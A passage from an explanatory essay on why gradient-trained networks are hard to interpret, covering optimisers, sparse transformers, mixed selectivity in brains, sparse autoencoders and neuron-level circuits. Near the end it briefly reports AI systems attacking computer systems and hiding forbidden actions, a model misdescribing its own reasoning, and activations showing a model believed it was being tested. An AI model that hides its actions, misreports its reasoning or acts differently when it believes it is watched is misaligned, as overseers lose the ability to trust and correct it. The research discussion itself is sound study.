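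Singh then tested transformers, in which part of the attention mechanism depends only on the product of two weight matrices, so rotating both together doesn't change what the network computes. Singh trained pairs of small transformers that differed only by such a rotation, using the same data in the same order. Both copies kept computing the same function under SGD, apart from rounding errors, but under Adam they diverged at the first step, and by the end of training their matrix products differed by 56%.

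Optimisers can also affect which features a network uses. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) trained networks on images that contained a digit and an added pixel that helped to predict the label. The pixel played a larger part in the network trained with Muon than in the one trained with SGD on the same data.

This evidence makes it plausible that the choice of optimiser affects readability, as the tidier skull networks trained with Muon also suggest. But the number of dimensions a representation uses is a poor measure of readability, because even a few dimensions may not line up with individual neurons. Not all newer optimisers reduce that number, either. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026) reports that a medium-sized GPT-2 model used slightly more dimensions with Muon (29.7) than with Adam (28.3).

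### An activation function that discourages mixing

Researchers have also tried to make gradient descent produce readable neurons by changing the network. In 2022, Elhage, Hume and others at Anthropic introduced the softmax linear unit (SoLU), an activation function that weakens any pattern spread over many neurons:

SoLU(x)ᵢ = xᵢ · exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ)

In a layer of four neurons, inputs of (4, 0, 0, 0) give an output of 3.79 from the first neuron and zero from the others. Inputs of (2, 2, 2, 2) have the same overall strength (sum of squares), but each neuron outputs only 0.5. Each active neuron's output is therefore 95% of its input in the concentrated pattern and 25% in the spread-out one.

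In blinded tests, SoLU raised the share of neurons that a person could quickly explain from 35% to 60%. However, it made the models perform worse until the researchers added a normalisation step after it. Normalisation rescales a layer's output to a standard size, so it can amplify the faint, spread-out patterns that SoLU has weakened. SoLU may therefore have made some neurons clearer while making other features even harder to find. It changed how strongly neurons responded but not how many there were, and the network could still benefit from representing more features than it had neurons.

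### Transformers with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) restricted the connections instead, training language models on Python code with almost all the weights set to zero. A neuron with only a few connections can't easily spread a concept over many coordinates of the residual stream.

The training used AdamW and ordinary backpropagation. After each step, the program kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. It started with all the weights and gradually lowered the number it kept, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained nonzero. The models also kept only about a quarter of the activations at each point.

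To measure interpretability, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible next tokens. One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do it when they froze the activity of everything outside the circuit at its average value. The circuits in sparse models had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in dense models that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit from a sparse model badly damaged the model's performance on the task.

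The circuit for quotation marks has 12 parts and nine connections. One early neuron detects quotation marks of either kind. Another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head then uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string. That value determines the closing mark.

A second circuit determines whether the model closes one list or two nested ones. It detects opening brackets, averages the signal over all the tokens so far, and closes two lists if the average is high enough. Two opening brackets give an average of 0.2 among 10 tokens but only 0.02 among 100, so this explanation predicts that the model will fail to recognise nesting in long lists. It did fail, and so did dense models of similar ability. The explanation therefore passed the test of understanding that Sharkey and colleagues proposed,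 which is whether it can predict behaviour on unfamiliar inputs.

Researchers examined only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. The third, which tracks whether a variable is a set or a string, was only partly interpretable. Even in the circuit for quotation marks, the meaning of some parts varied across the training data. Gao and colleagues accept that a small circuit is not always understandable.

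*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) later examined single weights in these models and reported that a substantial fraction of the surviving weights could be explained individually, far more than in dense models. This is a stricter test than circuit size, because one weight can take part in many circuits and do something different in each.

### What the extra computation buys

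Gao and colleagues estimate that these models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, both to train and to run. They also had difficulty keeping the models interpretable beyond a few tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect this kind of model ever to match the efficiency of dense ones, or to reach the level of the most capable models.

Because of that drawback, they also tried to use sparse models to explain dense ones. They trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with layers called bridges that translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to choose the other mark. A similar test on a different task had a weaker effect. These results are early, but they suggest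 that some findings about a sparse model also apply to a dense one.

Networks trained with gradient descent therefore need not be as hard to interpret as ordinary language models. The orderly image networks produced by pruning and regularisation had already suggested this, and the sparse transformers show that it also holds for language models, at least small ones.

This trade-off is some evidence for the economy explanation. With the total number of weights fixed, allowing fewer nonzero weights made the circuits smaller and the predictions worse. With the number of nonzero weights fixed, widening the model improved both. The comparison with dense models doesn't isolate the effect of sparsity, because the sparse models also had more neurons, which reduces the need to share them. The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes a similar trade-off in toy models, where more neurons per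 layer meant less polysemanticity and more computation.

Some of the 100- to 1,000-fold increase in compute comes from inefficiency rather than from giving up a dense code. If one weight in 1,000 is nonzero and the computer still multiplies by every weight, 99.9% of the multiplications are by zero. Software that skipped the zeros could avoid some of this work, although current hardware handles scattered weights inefficiently. Gao and colleagues also say that their training leaves many neurons permanently inactive. A better training method might reduce the compute needed without making the networks any harder to interpret.

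Researchers also disagree about whether readable neurons reduce performance in general. *Unboxing the Black Box* cites one study in which making neurons less monosemantic improved a model, and another in which more monosemantic models were more capable. The sparse transformers still had some mixing, especially on harder tasks, where concepts were often spread over several neurons that also did other things. Gao and colleagues suggest that a little superposition may be useful to a network whatever the constraints, or that their models were still too narrow. Their models had thousands of neurons per layer, while a typical SAE has millions of features.

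## What brains show

The brain is also a learning network, and it probably doesn't use backpropagation in the form that engineers do, though nobody knows what rule it uses instead. Some of its neurons have clear meanings, but many respond to mixtures of features that look as arbitrary as those in a language model. If gradient descent were the main reason artificial networks are hard to interpret, neurons in the brain might have clearer meanings than they do.

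### Neurons that respond to combinations

The prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, helps animals plan and follow rules. *Why neurons mix* (Fusi, Miller and Rigotti, 2016) reports that when monkeys learn a demanding task, about 40% of randomly sampled neurons in this region take part. If each neuron could do only one job, a monkey would run out of prefrontal neurons after two or three tasks. Instead, many of these neurons respond to combinations of what the animal sees, remembers and is about to do. Neuroscientists call this mixed selectivity, the biological counterpart of polysemanticity.

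Fusi and colleagues argue that mixing makes information easier to use. Suppose an animal should press a lever when exactly one of a sound and a light is present. Let a be 1 if the sound is present and 0 if not, and define b the same way for the light. A later neuron adds up its weighted inputs and a constant, and signals a press if the total is above zero. If one input neuron responds to the sound and another to the light, the total is w₁a + w₂b + c. It must be positive for the sound alone and for the light alone, and adding those two totals gives w₁ + w₂ + 2c > 0. It must be negative when neither or both are present, and adding those totals gives w₁ + w₂ + 2c < 0. These inequalities contradict each other, so no weights work.

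A third neuron that fires only when both are present solves the problem:

| Sound (a) | Light (b) | Third neuron (ab) | a + b − 2ab − 0.5 | Press? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | No |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | Yes |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.5 | No |

The third neuron has to combine its inputs nonlinearly. A neuron that fired in proportion to a + b wouldn't help, because the readout can already compute that sum. The rotated code for the discs doesn't help either, because it mixes size and brightness linearly.

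The benefit grows quickly with the number of variables. With four on-off variables and one specialised neuron for each, a simple readout can make 1,882 of the 65,536 possible yes-or-no classifications, or less than 3%. With enough neurons that respond to combinations of variables, it can make all of them. Fusi and colleagues express this in terms of dimensionality, the number of independent directions in which a population's activity varies between situations. For the 100 situations made by two variables with ten values each, specialised neurons can use at most 19 dimensions, while neurons that respond to varied nonlinear mixtures of the variables can use all 100.

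Superposition mixes features because there are too few neurons, whereas the lever example adds a neuron to make the next step simple. A network with plenty of neurons could therefore still benefit from mixed selectivity. The added neuron also has a clear meaning, "both are present", although an experimenter who tested its response to each variable separately would call it mixed.

Rigotti, Barak and colleagues looked for this advantage in recordings of 237 prefrontal neurons from two monkeys (*The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, 2013). On each trial, a monkey saw two different objects from a set of four and had to remember them in order. One of two kinds of memory test followed. The 12 possible ordered pairs of objects and two kinds of test make 24 situations. The researchers estimated the dimensionality of the neural activity by counting the ways of dividing these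 situations into two groups that a linear readout could learn. Neurons specialised for the first object, the second object or the kind of test could provide at most eight dimensions, but the recorded activity had well over eight.

When the monkeys made mistakes, the dimensionality collapsed, even though the objects they had seen could still be decoded from the activity. Rigotti and colleagues could also decode each aspect of the task from the population after removing every neuron's overall preference for it, so someone studying the neurons one at a time would have missed that information.

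Mice show a similar effect in a navigation task where the correct turn depends on the combination of a remembered cue and a later one. *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* reports that cells in the retrosplenial cortex, an area involved in navigation, carried 86% less information about this combination on error trials. The mice finished those trials at their usual speed, which suggests they weren't simply inattentive. Neither experiment proves that losing the mixed code caused the errors, because a memory failure could have caused both the loss and the errors.

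Mixing also has a drawback, because a readout with many dimensions can fit the noise in a few examples and then fail on new ones. Fusi and colleagues therefore expect the brain to discard irrelevant dimensions as well as create useful ones. *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action* (2024) reports both specialised and mixed neurons in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys that compared two numbers. The population represented the final decision in a few dimensions, and that code carried over to new pairs of numbers.

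Some apparent mixing is an artifact of the experiment. If a mouse always runs fastest in the middle of a track, a neuron that tracks only speed will seem to track location too. *INTENSE* (2026) attributes about 40% of the apparent mixed selectivity in one set of hippocampal recordings to such correlations. The remaining mixing was concentrated in a small share of the neurons. The same problem could inflate counts of polysemantic neurons in language models, since topics in text are also correlated.

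### Cells that respond to one person

Doctors sometimes implant electrodes in the brains of people with severe epilepsy, which gives researchers a rare chance to record single human neurons. In 2005, Quian Quiroga and colleagues reported that one such neuron fired for seven different pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston but not for 80 pictures of other people, animals and places. *Perceptual and contextual awareness* recounts that some such neurons also respond to a person's written name and to a synthetic voice saying it. Another fired for Halle Berry even when masked as Catwoman. These neurons, called concept cells, are in the medial temporal lobe, a region that includes the hippocampus and is important for memory.

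Some concept cells respond to more than one concept. *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* reports that the Aniston neuron also fired for Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in *Friends*, but not for a picture of Aniston with Brad Pitt. A neuron that fired for Oprah Winfrey also responded, though more weakly, to Whoopi Goldberg. *A theory of the brain* mentions one neuron that fired for both the Tower of Pisa and the Eiffel Tower, and another that fired for a spider and a snake. These pairs are related, unlike the Korean text and HTTP requests that activated a single neuron in the small language model.

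Unrelated pairs would be easy to miss, though, because a patient sees so few pictures. Suppose someone knows 10,000 people, places and things, a neuron responds to 50 of them at random, and the experimenters test 80. The chance that the neuron responds to exactly one of the 80 is 27%, and the chance that it responds to two or more is 6%. Of the neurons that respond to any of the 80, about four in five will therefore seem to stand for a single concept.

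The recordings fit poorly with the opposite assumption, that each neuron responds to just one of the 10,000 concepts. If that were so, a test of 80 concepts would find the right one for fewer than one neuron in 100, and concept cells would be much harder to find than they are. Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues made a more careful version of this argument in 2006 and estimated that a typical cell responds to between 50 and 150 concepts. Cells that respond to several concepts are also possible in theory. *Toward Reflective Spiking Neural Networks Exploiting Memristive Devices* describes a model neuron with a Hebbian-type rule that can pick out one stimulus from a large set with about 30 inputs, and can detect several unrelated stimuli with about 300.

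The medial temporal lobe is also unusual. Rey, Gori and colleagues (2020), in *Single Neuron Coding of Identity in the Human Hippocampal Formation*, contrast its selective neurons with the graded responses found throughout the neocortex. Graded responses can still be orderly, as Chang and Tsao found in face-selective neurons, which respond roughly in proportion to a face's position along particular directions in a space of about 50 dimensions. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* (2026) suggests a similar pattern in V4, a middle stage of the visual system, where many neurons respond on a scale from the kind of image that excites them least to the kind that excites them most. Studying only the most exciting images would therefore reveal just one end of what such a neuron encodes.

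### The superposition catastrophe

The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers argues that brains need selective neurons to keep several things in mind at once. When two distributed patterns are active together, they can blend into one that fits other items equally well. Researchers call this the superposition catastrophe.

The codes for 100 animals in the first section show how this happens. In the dense code, two animals together typically turn on five of the seven units. A quarter of all possible patterns use only those five units, so about 25 of the animals fit the activity. In the sparse code, two animals that share no unit turn on four of the 15 units. Four units can form six pairs, so at most six animals fit. In the local code, only the two correct animals fit.

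Bowers, Vankov and colleagues tested the idea in 2014 with a recurrent network that had to hold words in memory. The network developed units that stood for single letters or words when it had to hold several words at once, and it developed more of these units as the number of words increased. Because the network learned by backpropagation, this is good evidence that the objective is important. In the toy models of superposition, features that were often active together similarly tended to get separate dimensions.

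The argument doesn't require one neuron per concept. The sparse code for animals already greatly reduces the ambiguity, and a code with more units could reduce it further even if each unit still took part in several concepts. The argument applies only where the brain has to combine items, because a dense code causes no confusion when one item is active at a time.

### Axes shared by brains and networks

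If the meanings of single neurons were an accident of learning, they should differ between brains even when the populations carry the same information. Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) tested this prediction in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*.

Their test matches each unit in one system with the most similar unit in another and measures how well the pairs agree on new stimuli. It repeats the comparison after rotating one system's axes. Suppose two networks each have one unit for a disc's size and one for its brightness. The matched units have a correlation of 1. Rotating one network by 45 degrees lowers the best correlation to 0.71 but doesn't change the distances between stimuli. A drop like this means that the two systems share axes as well as geometry. The fMRI comparisons of learning rules relied mostly on distances, so they couldn't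 detect shared axes.

Khosla and colleagues found shared axes between individuals, between artificial networks with different architectures and objectives, and between brains and networks trained on the same sense. They also report that the natural axes need fewer active neurons and less wiring to later stages than rotated ones. Brains have more reason than most artificial networks to limit both, because every spike uses energy and every connection takes up space.

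Agreement is much weaker for language. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) compared 12 language models with fMRI recordings from people reading sentences. They matched each voxel, a small block of brain tissue, with a single unit in the model. Rotating the model's axes lowered the average correlation from 0.065 to 0.054 in one experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 in another. The drop occurred in all 12 models, so it is unlikely to be chance, but the correlations were very small even before rotation. A rotation chosen to maximise the agreement did better than the original axes, whereas in vision the original axes come much closer to the best rotation.

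Evidence from vision also counts against widespread shared axes. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* reports that people share many dimensions of visual representation, but only about the first ten appear in the same places in different brains. The rest can be detected only after rotating each person's data separately. Imperfect alignment of the brains could explain some of this. Each voxel also averages the activity of many neurons, so agreement or disagreement between voxels is weak evidence about how easy single neurons are to interpret.

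Shared axes can arise without a shared learning rule. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that if two networks solve a hard enough task with almost no spare capacity, and their neighbouring layers are the same up to a linear map, then their individual units must match too. As the earlier ReLU example suggests, networks that match in this way on both sides of an activation function can hardly differ by a rotation. Brains and large artificial networks have spare capacity, so the theorem may describe them only loosely.

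The importance of faces and food to survival also can't be the whole explanation. *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks* (2025) points out that artificial networks develop selective units without any information that such categories matter to people. *Universal dimensions of visual representation* (2025) examined over 200,000 dimensions from networks with varied architectures and tasks, and found some that recur across all the networks. If natural images lead such different systems to the same features, similarity between a brain and a network trained by backpropagation is weak evidence that the two learn in the same way.

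Shared units are also not always easy to interpret. Two systems could share a unit that responds to the same odd mixture of features, and de Varda and colleagues stress that a privileged axis can still be polysemantic.

### Sparse dictionaries for brain data

Neuroscientists have begun to use tools developed for polysemantic networks. *NLDisco* applies sparse autoencoders to neural recordings to find features that correspond to particular behaviours or surroundings. *Beyond Black Boxes* (2025) applies one to a transformer trained on such recordings, so the features describe the transformer's model of the brain and may not be the brain's own.

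A related method called DUNL breaks activity into separate events. Researchers have used it on neurons that respond to whisker movements, smell areas of the cortex, and fibres that release dopamine. The Kempner Institute's *Mechanistic Interpretability* points out that a person still has to label the components, and that nobody knows whether they are the true ones. This is hard to check because, as the identifiability results show, a dictionary can reconstruct the activity well with the wrong features.

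In *Disentangling Superpositions*, Zeng and Gallant used features from a language model to predict fMRI activity while people listened to stories. They converted the model's dense word codes into sparse ones with interpretable dimensions. The sparse codes predicted the activity as well as the dense ones, and let Zeng and Gallant separate the overlapping responses to time, space and number. So at least some of the apparent tangle in earlier maps came from the coordinates researchers had chosen to describe the words.

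### The microprocessor experiment

Neuroscience methods are hard to judge on a brain because nobody knows the right answer. In *Could a neuroscientist understand a microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2016) therefore tried standard methods on a chip that engineers already understood, the MOS 6502 processor used in the Apple I. A simulation gave them the state of all 3,510 transistors they analysed while the chip ran three video games.

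They first disabled the transistors one at a time, as a neuroscientist might study the effects of brain damage. In 1,560 cases none of the games would start, and in 186 cases only one game failed. Those 186 transistors perform simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that happen to matter for that one game, so it would be misleading to call some of them "Donkey Kong transistors".

Next they looked at what made each transistor switch on. Some transistors responded strongly to the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, although none of the five shown in the paper directly helped set it. A method for inferring which parts of the chip influence each other found some real connections and missed others. When they reduced the activity of the whole chip to six patterns, some of these matched the clock and the signal for reading or writing memory. These signals are real, but finding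 them does little to explain how the processor computes.

An engineer would explain the chip in terms of registers, which store numbers, and adders, which add them. None of the methods recovered that explanation. The chip has one type of transistor, no random noise and a modular design that its designers intended to make sense, and Jonas and Kording had its complete wiring diagram. Part of the difficulty in understanding brains, and probably artificial networks, must therefore come from the methods rather than from a messy internal code.

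The experiment was a harsh test in one respect, because each game uses most of the chip's functions at once. Jonas and Kording accept that the damage experiments might have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation. Interpretability researchers can design inputs that isolate one operation, as Gao and colleagues did with quotation marks. In the version published in 2017, Jonas and Kording recommend testing methods on systems whose workings are already known. Comparisons between learning rules need the same check, because if a method misses the structure in an orderly network, finding none in another network doesn't show that the structure is absent.

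### Limits of the brain as a comparison

The brain is a poor control for gradient descent. An engineer can record every unit in an artificial network, whereas the 237 neurons in the monkey study are a tiny fraction of the prefrontal cortex. In human studies, doctors choose the electrode locations for clinical reasons, as Rey, Ison and colleagues note in *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* (2014). Neurons that respond to very few things may also stay silent throughout a session and be missing from the data, which would make the brain look more mixed than it is.

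Brains also don't start learning from random weights, because evolution and development lay down much of the wiring before an animal has any experience. The evolved networks described earlier became more modular when connections were penalized. A neuron in the visual cortex could be easy to interpret because of inherited wiring, pressure to limit spikes and connections, or the statistics of natural images, regardless of the rule that adjusts its synapses.

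Mixed selectivity is more informative. The brain almost certainly doesn't run standard backpropagation, so that algorithm can't be necessary for neurons to respond to several things. But the brain may approximate gradients by some other means, so gradients could still be involved. Jonas and Kording even suggest that researchers' difficulty understanding deep learning is a reason to expect the brain to be hard to understand, if it uses "anything like gradient descent on a cost function".

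## How hard gradient-trained language models are to read

Most complaints about unreadable networks concern large language models, and developers train all the leading ones with gradient descent. Deciding whether gradient descent is to blame requires first knowing how disorderly these models are, and researchers' answers to that question have changed a great deal since 2023.

### From neurons to dictionaries

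In 2023, Bricken and colleagues concluded that the neuron was not a natural unit for people to understand, because so many neurons responded to seemingly unrelated inputs. According to Cammarata, who started an OpenAI project that same year, only about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable even by the project's most generous measure. Many researchers therefore gave up on neurons and trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) instead.

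In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. One feature was active when the input mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge, in English or another language, or showed it in a photograph. When they held this feature at a high value, the model began to describe itself as the bridge, so the feature could affect the model's behaviour.

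Even this dictionary was incomplete. The model could name every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them. About 65% of the 34 million features never activated in a test on 10 million tokens.

The features an SAE finds also depend on its size. Bricken and colleagues trained an SAE with 512 features and found one for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. When they used 4,096 features, they found three, with one active for the letters, one for the digits, and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text. The method provides no way to tell which set of features the network itself uses.

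An SAE feature can also fail to activate on some inputs it should cover. Suppose a network has one direction for "starts with S" and another, at right angles to it, for the word "short". An SAE could represent "short" with both features, each at strength 1, for a total activity of 2. It could instead use a single feature halfway between the two directions, which reproduces the same activations at a strength of √2 (about 1.41), so the penalty on activity favours it. The "starts with S" feature then does not activate on "short", although the network still represents the first letter. The gap in this example comes entirely from the SAE's objective. Chanin and colleagues found gaps like this in real SAEs in 2024 and called the effect absorption.

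SAEs leave part of the activity unexplained, too. Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that replacing the real activations at one point in a language model with an SAE's reconstruction usually makes the model as bad at predicting text as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Papers often reported the loss on an ordinary scale, which made this damage look small. A rise in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0, because reducing loss takes more computation the lower it already is. The estimate relies on extrapolated scaling curves, and SAEs have changed since then. But tracing a whole circuit means inserting SAEs at many layers, which can add to the damage.

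Some features are also hard to interpret because they are not single directions. In 2024, Engels and colleagues found that some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. An SAE might describe the circle with seven separate features, but that list would not show that Tuesday comes between Monday and Wednesday. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Anthropic, *Transformer Circuits Thread*, October 2025) describes a model that predicts line breaks by tracking the number of characters in the current line as a position on a curve that winds through several dimensions. Each SAE feature covers only part of the curve.

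### Circuits traced in neurons

Arora and colleagues argue that earlier work on circuits compared neurons unfairly with SAE features, because it used the neurons' summed output instead of their individual activations. In a transformer, each neuron multiplies its activation by a fixed list of numbers and adds the result to the residual stream. The sum of these results has 4,096 entries per layer in Llama 3.1 8B, and a single active neuron can change nearly all of them. The activation function acts on the neurons and not on the sum, so only the neurons form a privileged basis.

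Arora and colleagues compared the two choices on a grammar task. Given "The secretaries near the cars", for example, Llama should prefer "have" to "has". They ranked the neurons by importance, left the top ones working, and fixed all the others at their average activations. They then calculated the circuit's faithfulness:

faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_none) / (m_model − m_none)

Here m is the model's lead, its score for the right verb minus its score for the wrong one, and m_none is the lead when every neuron is fixed. For example, the faithfulness is 0.95 if the lead is 4 for the full model, 3.8 for the circuit alone and 0 with every neuron fixed. A reverse test fixed only the circuit, which should remove the lead.

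Circuits made of neurons turned out to be about 100 times smaller than circuits made of output entries. The remaining gap between neurons and SAE features closed with a better way of ranking them. This method, called RelP, treats the nonlinear steps as fixed multipliers for the input in question, so one backward pass gives an estimate of every neuron's effect. About 200 neurons were then enough for nearly perfect scores, in a model that has 458,752. (A neuron that matters at two tokens counts twice.)

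The main comparison used SAEs from a single published set, so better SAEs might do better again, although two Gemma models with different SAEs gave similar results. The sentences also followed only four templates.

In a second test, Arora and colleagues examined what the neurons mean by asking Llama for the capital of the state containing Dallas. For this question, 257 neurons each accounted for at least 0.5% of the combined score of the five most likely next tokens. The researchers picked 23 of these with meaningful descriptions, which fell into six groups, including "Dallas", "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the two Texas neurons made the model name the capitals of other states. Adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron changed the answer from the capital to the state on most of 50 such questions.

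So some steps of the reasoning depend on neurons with recognisable roles. But steering the "state" group never changed the top answer. The selection also leaves out 234 of the 257 neurons, in addition to 12 that the researchers had already excluded by hand. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### Single neurons in larger models

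In many newer language models, a neuron's activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, so the neuron either adds its list of numbers or subtracts it. Cammarata calls these the neuron's two poles and counts them separately. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remained unexplained. This way of counting makes neurons look easier to interpret, because a neuron with an unrelated job on each side counts as two poles with one job each. It still seems reasonable, since later layers can separate the two jobs by sign.

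Cammarata thinks that most neurons that seem to mix unrelated features started with one feature and expanded from it. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Anyone who saw only the finished neuron might call it polysemantic. Other neurons seemed mixed because of the tools used to study them. A neuron for the Titanic seemed to respond to unrelated passages, but in many of them the next word was "boat", which the tool missed because it covered only the preceding text.

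Under the economy explanation, a shortage of neurons forces unrelated features to share them, so smaller networks should contain more arbitrary mixtures. Cammarata trained improved versions of the image classifier InceptionV1 over a 300-fold range of sizes and found that the small ones had broader neurons instead. One neuron might cover cars in general where a larger network had several for different kinds of car. This result fits the explanation poorly. The experiment is a good test for images, but language may be different, because an image classifier can drop detail and still be nearly right, whereas a language model loses accuracy on every rare name and fact it fails to store. The essay is presented as a working hypothesis.

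Tigges and colleagues, including Cammarata, ran more systematic tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Zeroing the weakest 92.2% of its expert neurons' activations raised the loss by only 2.9%. AI agents also wrote descriptions of neurons, and a judge model used the descriptions to predict how active each neuron would be at each token. Where a neuron was strongly active, replacing its activations with these predictions undid 73% of the repairable damage from removing it. Models could also use the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

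Weak activations are harder to describe, and Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are truly polysemantic. Their argument depends on strong activations having most of the influence.

Shone and Dunlap, working in an Anthropic research programme, judged neurons by what they contribute to the model's output. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This doesn't mean that 99% of neurons contribute only one concept, because a neuron could contribute unrelated concepts on different occasions. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning when they moved it to most other layers, which answers an older worry that each layer might use its own code.

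In a companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) checked whether readable neurons are useful. Neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did. They usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but better than keyword search. This makes them practical tools, though a neuron can be effective for controlling a behaviour without fully explaining it.

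The percentages can also hide an increase in the number of neurons needed. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the test of removing weak activations on 23 open models, with the same limit of 2.9% on the rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that had to stay fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has about 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed for each token rose about twentyfold, from about 14,000 to 290,000. Neurons may well become cleaner as models grow, while fully explaining a single prediction becomes more work.

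### Patchworks of local rules

A network can have readable neurons and still be badly organised. For example, a thousand neurons might each follow a clear rule for one special case when a single general rule would cover them all. This network would be fractured in Kumar and colleagues' sense.

The best-known case is a small transformer that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves. In 2022, Li and colleagues recovered the state of the board from the model's activations and showed that editing this internal board changed its predicted moves to match. They needed a nonlinear probe to recover the board. Neel Nanda then found that a linear one was enough if it classified discs as the current player's or the opponent's instead of as black or white, so some of the apparent disorder had come from how the researchers labeled the discs.

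A later forum post, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024), reports that the model calculates the state of the board using many separate rules, each about a small part of the board. One rule might be that if a player has just moved on a particular square, and certain neighbouring squares are in certain states, then a particular disc changes colour. The rules of Othello are the same everywhere on the board, so the model's use of separate local rules is a plausible case of fracture.

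But the reason may be the architecture rather than gradient descent. The model receives the 60 possible moves as 60 unrelated tokens, and its architecture doesn't encode which squares are neighbours, so it has to learn the geometry separately for each square. A convolutional network applies the same weights all over the board, so with gradient descent it could learn one rule for capturing discs that works everywhere. Training such a network on the same games would help separate the effect of the architecture from that of the learning rule.

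Language models do arithmetic in a similarly piecemeal way. Nikankin and colleagues, in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), traced simple sums to a small set of neurons, each of which responds to a numerical pattern and raises the scores of answers that fit it. Suppose one neuron raises the scores of answers from 90 to 99 and another raises the scores of answers that end in 5. Together they give 95 the highest score, although neither can add. These combinations explained most of the models' accuracy, even early in training.

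*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, a 2025 article from Anthropic, reports that when Claude adds 36 and 59, one pathway estimates the size of the sum while another works out its last digit. When asked how it got 95, however, Claude described carrying the one, as taught in school, so its explanation did not match the mechanism it had used.

This method is more coherent than it looks. If the estimate is within 4 of the true sum, only one number that close to the estimate has the right last digit, so the two pathways together always give the right answer. A person would find the method unfamiliar, but it needs both pathways. Some of what researchers call a bag of heuristics may be a compact algorithm they haven't yet recognised, as happened with the clock arithmetic in the first section.

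Kumar and colleagues point to behaviour as a sign of fracture. For example, GPT-3, a model from 2020, added up a short list of stationery correctly but got the same sum wrong when the items were farm birds. A model with one general ability to count should do equally well on both. Current models no longer make this mistake, but they may still lack a unified way to count, because a model with enough separate counting circuits would also get every common case right. Equally, GPT-3 might have had a single, unreliable circuit that failed on some wordings. Distinguishing these possibilities requires looking inside the model, for example by checking whether the same neurons count both pencils and ducks.

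### Describing activity instead of explaining it

The two best-known interpretability teams, at Google DeepMind and Anthropic, have both moved away from trying to explain whole networks. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their DeepMind team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems whose solutions it could measure. Lindsey (2026) reported a similar change at Anthropic on December 3, 2026, in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The Anthropic team used to aim for a full account of a model's mechanisms, which has proved difficult, and now favours work that could improve safety within 18 months.

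Difficulty was only part of the reason for switching to quicker methods. Lindsey also says that the need to understand models has become more urgent, because AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Newer models can also solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people learn less from reading what they write. Under this pressure, a team might switch even if the slower methods were going well.

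Translating activations into text is one of the methods that has made progress. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model they want to study. One copy turns an activation pattern x into a passage of text. The other has to reconstruct the pattern from the text alone, producing x̂. Reinforcement learning trains both copies to reduce the error:

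‖x − x̂‖²

If the text leaves out something important about x, the second copy can't recover it, so training favours informative descriptions.

This objective rewards reconstruction whether or not the text is readable or true, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code. Starting from a model that already writes ordinary prose makes this less likely, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative during training in all three Claude models they tested. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases where the model's activations represented the belief that it was being tested, although its written output didn't mention this. Other methods supported these findings.

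The approach is probably more tractable because it can describe what an activation pattern represents without explaining how the network computed it. It also doesn't need a complete list of features in advance, since a new combination of ordinary words can describe a state that nobody has catalogued. However, a fluent description may contain errors that are hard to spot. Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring on such tools, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

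### What remains hard if neurons are readable

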